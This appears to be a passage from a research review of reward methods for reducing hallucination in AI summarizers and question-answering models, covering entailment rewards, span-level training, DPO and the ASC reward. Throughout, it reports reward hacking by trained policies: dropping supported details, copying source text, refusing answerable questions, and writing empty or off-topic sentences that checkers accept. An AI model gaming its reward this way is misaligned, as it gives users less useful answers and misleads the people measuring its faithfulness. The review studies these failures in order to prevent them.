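| Gated | 1.08% | 27.54 |

Rewarding writing alone more than tripled the hallucination rate. The responses also grew steadily longer during training, which gave them more room for errors. But this policy was trained only on creative writing prompts, where invention is welcome. The result shows that a tendency to invent can carry over to summarization, but it doesn't show that rewarding overall preferences between summaries would have the same effect. On a question-answering test, the same policy's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.29% to 2.66%.

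The gate applies the strict rule, so good writing can't make up for an invented detail, as it can when the rewards are averaged. But the gate accounts for only part of the result. The gated policy's training shifted from mostly creative writing to mostly tasks that require faithfulness. With a constant mix of the two, the gated reward gave a rate of 4.09%, no better than the plain average of both rewards. With the order reversed, it gave 9.64%, worse than no training at all.

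The same reward model trained the policies and judged their summaries, which makes the low hallucination rates less reliable than the 24.31% for the policy trained on writing alone. On human-labeled summaries from RAGTruth, the reward model missed 39% of those that contained a hallucination, so a policy that avoids only the errors it can detect would appear nearly perfect. The policy trained on writing alone was not rewarded for avoiding those errors. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not have anyone check the summaries by hand.

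### Marking the exact words

All the methods so far train on a judgment of the whole summary, even if the feedback began with single sentences, so the accurate words in a rejected summary lose probability along with the invented ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to penalize only the invented words in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the unfaithful passages in about 112,000 summaries.

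The researchers compared three ways of using these marks. Two of them change the loss for each marked token. If the policy gives such a token the probability p, and ε is the weight of the unfaithful examples, the terms are

gradient ascent: ε × log p

unlikelihood training: −ε × log(1 − p)

Both terms fall as the token becomes less likely. When p drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the gradient ascent term, log p, falls from −0.69 to −4.6 and has no lower limit, so the policy can always gain substantially by making the token even less likely. The unlikelihood term falls from 0.69 to 0.01 and cannot go below zero, so there is little left to gain. This may explain why gradient ascent worked only with a weight of about 0.01 and could otherwise leave the model unable to write coherent text, while unlikelihood training still helped at 0.7. The third method, task vector negation, fine-tunes a separate copy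 of the model on unfaithful summaries and subtracts part of the resulting weight change from the original model.

On chat conversations, GPT-4o rated the baseline version of Llama 3.1 8B at 4.58 out of 5 for faithfulness. Gradient ascent raised this to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. All three methods also scored higher than the baseline on AlignScore, a separate trained checker. Results from a third metric, BARTScore, mostly conflicted with these, but BARTScore measures how probable a text is under another model, and the researchers doubt that it suits methods that deliberately lower the probability of certain words.

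In one example conversation, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons from a store, and he tells her to text him the address. In the baseline's summary, Robert helps "by providing the address", which reverses the roles. After unlikelihood training, the summary correctly says that he asked for it. After task vector negation, the summary says that Pam gave him the address, which she hasn't yet done, and that she also wanted his help with shopping, cooking and cleaning.

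These results don't establish that marking exact words is better than labeling whole summaries. The baseline trained only on faithful summaries, so the other policies may have improved simply because they also trained on unfaithful ones. GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave the main test scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how reliable its marks are. They did no human evaluation and didn't compare their methods with DPO, which could have used the same summaries as ordinary preference pairs.

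## What goes wrong when faithfulness itself is the reward?

Developers might reward faithfulness alone because overall preferences can favor invented details. A policy can then earn more reward without getting better at summarizing the source, either by leaving out every detail that might be wrong or by copying the source word for word.

### Training on an entailment score

Roit and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from entailment feedback. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT baseline and writes a summary. The large entailment classifier from *TRUE* then estimates the probability P that the source entails it. At the end of the summary, the policy receives

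reward = (1 − α) × log P + α × log(probability under baseline / probability under policy)

Here log P is 0, its maximum, when P is 1, −0.69 when P is 0.5, and −4.6 when P is 0.01. The other logarithm, averaged over many summaries, acts as the KL penalty. The weight α therefore sets the balance between faithfulness, as the classifier estimates it, and closeness to the baseline.

An invented example shows how much α matters. Suppose the baseline is 50 times as likely to write a summary with a doubtful detail as the same summary without it, and P is 0.50 with the detail and 0.95 without. At the exact optimum of this objective, training multiplies the odds of leaving the detail out by

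(0.95 / 0.50)^((1 − α) / α)

With α at 0.2, the factor is about 13, so the policy still usually includes the detail. With α at 0.1, the factor is about 320, and the policy usually drops it.

The main experiment used XSum and a model with 11 billion parameters. Three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries per method. The training set for the "filtered" model in the table left out reference summaries that failed the entailment check, and that model had no reinforcement learning.

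| | SFT baseline | Filtered | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures a main idea | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The two reinforcement learning runs also used different sampling temperatures, so α doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Still, the lightly regularized policy doubled the share of summaries that people found supported, a much larger gain than filtering with the same classifier achieved.

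Ratings for main ideas and conciseness also rose, which counts against the view that faithfulness must reduce quality. However, the rating guidelines favored a policy that drops details. A summary passed the main-idea question if it captured a main idea, and failed the conciseness question if it contained any detail that wasn't central. Raters were not asked to penalize a summary for omitting a useful secondary detail. That may be fair for one-sentence news summaries, but a rater who cared about coverage might have liked them less.

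The policy also had a lot to fix on XSum, since the baseline had learned from reference summaries and the raters found only 23.6% of those supported. On Reddit posts, where the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the baseline's summaries, the same training raised the rate to 99.4% and shortened the summaries by only 4%.

### Fewer details, fewer errors

To see how the policy earned its reward, Roit and colleagues followed its summaries of 200 articles through training, with α at 0.2. They examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between two saved versions of the policy, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. In 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16, it had changed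 the main claim, and in 8 it had swapped one detail for another. Some cases fell into more than one group.

These categories don't always identify what changed the verdict. In one case listed as an omission, a summary reports two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park. The later version omits the suspected crime, but it also changes the boy's age from three to four. If the article gives his age as four, the correction could have affected the verdict more than the omission did.

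Training should teach the policy to leave out unsupported details, but it becomes reward hacking when the policy also drops supported details because they carry some risk. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did this the most and ended up writing summaries about half as long as the references. Under the same settings, summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters hardly changed in length. The researchers suggest that a larger baseline model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty is better at preventing them.

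Copying played little part. In the 11-billion-parameter policy with α at 0.1, a measure similar to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

### Errors that the classifier accepts

After training with α at 0.1, the classifier rejected about 5% of the summaries, while people found 43% unsupported. So at least 38% passed the classifier but failed the human check. The gap was almost as large before training. The share of summaries passing each check rose by about 30 points, which means that the summaries did improve, but the classifier still missed many unsupported ones.

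By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the policy's 100 summaries unsupported. Of these, 28 contained a small invented detail, usually a name, number, place or role. Five contradicted the article and five had larger hallucinations. The classifier had accepted most of the summaries with small inventions.

One article mentions Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary calls him the Irish ambassador. He was the US ambassador to Ireland, so the title is roughly right, but the article doesn't support it. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on information from its training in such cases, as GPT-4o seems to have done when it accepted the correct name of an asteroid.

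Training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't penalize. It could make them more common if the policy learns to replace made-up claims the classifier catches with ones it misses.

### Two metrics instead of one

Combining metrics with different weaknesses might catch more errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines SummaC-Conv with SBERTScore, which measures how similar sentences are in meaning. A model wrote two similar summaries of each source, and the researchers kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. They then trained the model on the rest with DPO.

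Using metric scores directly as a reward often made the policy lose abilities it had learned before (catastrophic forgetting), unless both the policy and the metric's underlying model were large. This never happened with DPO.

The trained models scored higher in every setting on AlignScore, a faithfulness metric that wasn't used in training. On XSum, BART rose from 61.9 to 86.6 and Llama 3.2 3B from 86.1 to 88.7. Some models got worse when they were trained with only one metric. Training on pairs of similar summaries also worked better than training on dissimilar pairs, which raised BART only to 72.0. In FeedSum, too, the policy learned little about accuracy from pairs that differed mainly in style.

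The researchers then had GPT-4o mini compare summaries of 500 documents from each dataset for overall quality, with factuality as one of several criteria. In seven of eight comparisons, it preferred the summaries from before this training. It also preferred those of models trained on human preferences:

| Model, on Reddit posts | AlignScore before training | AlignScore after RLHF | AlignScore after DPO on the two metrics | How often GPT-4o mini preferred RLHF to DPO |
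|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 59.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 60.8% |

In its explanations, GPT-4o mini favored summaries with more detail. Ye and colleagues call much of that detail excessive and say their own policies left out unnecessary details to avoid errors. An AI labeler with these preferences would push a summarizer back toward summaries that AlignScore rates as less faithful.

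This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI judge can prefer less faithful summaries, but no person checked either side of the comparison. AlignScore may overrate summaries with little content, and the judge may have been right that some of them left out too much. The drop after RLHF also conflicts with Roit and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's human-feedback summaries were about as faithful as supervised ones.

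### Copying raises the reward

When the text is longer, a policy can also take the shortcut of copying its source. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write several-sentence answers to questions using retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that MiniCheck-7B classified as supported. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words were in runs of five or more words that appeared verbatim in the passages.

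Copied sentences are rarely unsupported. On ASQA, a question-answering dataset, the checker rejected 4.2% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 15.3% of those it wrote itself. Human labels in RAGTruth show an even wider gap, at 1.9% and 12.2%, so this isn't just a quirk of the checker. The reward for an answer is

own support rate + share copied × (copied support rate − own support rate)

At Qwen's rates, the average reward is 84.7% for an answer with no copied sentences, 90.3% for one that is half copied, and 95.8% for one that is fully copied. Copying raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

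The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The table includes two attempts to prevent copying, one with a KL penalty and one that adds a direct penalty on copied text. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it with only the question as its source. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

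| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

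Without a KL penalty, the policy copied a sentence or so and stopped. Adding the penalty kept copying at its original level, but the policy refused more often and wrote emptier answers. The starting model already refused some questions, so refusing more often was a fairly small change, and a KL penalty does little to discourage small changes.

Under the copy penalty, copied text earned no more reward than original text. But a refusal contains no copied text, and the checker often marks it as supported, so the policy declined almost two thirds of the questions. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained without either penalty, its most frequent sentences were instead "A film was made" and "A song was released". It received a reward of 99.8% but included the correct short answer only 0.5% of the time.

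### Crediting only what the model wrote itself

Pham and colleagues propose a reward called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if it is empty, or if the checker's probability of support, p, is 0.5 or less. Otherwise it earns

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This gives about 0.58 for p = 0.75, 0.85 for p = 0.9, and 1 for p = 1, so the policy gets more reward for sentences that the checker accepts with higher confidence.

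ASC also compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight sampled answers. Normal GRPO applies one adjustment to a whole answer, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest. In the paper's example, an answer consists of one copied, one empty and one well-supported original sentence. The checker accepts all three, so GRPO reinforces them all, while ASC reinforces only the third.

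The researchers tested four models on five datasets, with a separate language model as the judge. In the median case, the share of the models' own sentences that the judge rejected fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average error rate fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, and the share of copied text fell from 28% to 22%. Training reduced copying, refusals and empty sentences in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

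A simpler reward for each supported sentence, without ASC's tests for copying and emptiness, had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. But those models copied more than they had before training, on every dataset. ASC's main advantage is that it lowers the error rate while the model writes more supported sentences of its own.

Human annotators found a smaller improvement than the automatic judge did. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, they marked 33.2% of the original model's own sentences as unsupported, compared with 24.8% after ASC. That is a cut of about a quarter, whereas the automatic judge measured a 38% cut for the same model and dataset. The annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 comparisons and the original in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

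The improvement barely affected the preferences of two AI judges, which chose ASC's answers over the original model's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time (counting ties as half), even though they were prompted to weigh errors heavily. Most of the original answers contained few errors, so there may have been little improvement to detect in an overall comparison.

ASC also made models answer questions that the original model had rightly refused because the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge usually preferred the refusal.

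### Does this apply to summaries?

A reward based on the share of supported sentences should also encourage a summarizer to copy, because entailment checkers give higher scores to wording close to the source. But copying is less clearly a fault in a summary, since a few well-chosen sentences from a report can summarize it well. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards suit applications where readers want exact quotations.

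ASC would also need changes, because its test for empty sentences depends on a question, which a summary usually doesn't have. A developer might use the document's title instead, but the researchers didn't test this. For one-sentence summaries like those in XSum, comparing sentences is the same as comparing whole summaries, so only the new credit rule would matter.

The larger problem is that ASC doesn't measure importance. An original, well-supported sentence about a trivial point earns full credit. In question answering, the question partly limits this problem, but a summarizer has to choose the main points itself. All four models also wrote longer answers on average after ASC training, which is a drawback when the task is to be brief.

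### Adding rewards for coverage and quality

If a policy can satisfy a faithfulness reward by saying too little, an obvious remedy is to reward useful content as well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested this on long answers to factual questions. They checked claims against web search results, so they measured factuality, not faithfulness to a source. With F correct claims out of T, the reward was

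F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third is an overall AI preference, intended to keep the answer relevant. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the final judge of quality.

| Reward | Correct claims, share | Correct claims per answer | Win rate over original model |
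|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone didn't reduce detail. One reason may be that the reward divides the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus 1. The researchers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also lowers the scores of short answers. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with 30 claims scores 0.97.

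The policy learned another shortcut: adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this worse, although both factual scores improved. Adding the overall preference brought the win rate back above 50% but slightly lowered precision.

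An AI judge's overall preference can therefore be useful alongside a separate fact check, even if it is unreliable as the only signal. But Chen and colleagues evaluated the answers only with automated methods, and they warn that the policy may have adapted to the fact-checking system.

Work on summarization uses similar combinations. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer to condense an AI agent's past steps into memory. The reward measures how well hidden parts of the history can be reconstructed from the summary, counting both how much is recovered and how much of the reconstruction is correct. A summary that repeated almost everything would score well, so *SUMONE* subtracts a penalty for length. *MaxIM* (2026), which updates a running summary turn by turn, combines a reward for sufficient information with a smaller one for consistency.

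Some rewards that balance several goals don't check faithfulness. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a length reward with a score for how well the summary matches the sources' topics. This combination could fail to penalize an invented detail that is on topic.

As with FeedSum's averages, a reward that adds up several scores lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) favors balanced summaries by using a measure called hypervolume, which in its simplest form multiplies the scores. A summary with 0.9 for fluency and 0.3 for consistency has the same sum as one with 0.6 for both, but its product is 0.27 instead of 0.36. The method scored higher overall than GRPO, with more even results across consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency. However,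 a product can still reward fluency at the expense of faithfulness. A summary with 0.9 for fluency and 0.5 for consistency has a product of 0.45, so it would beat the balanced one despite being less faithful.
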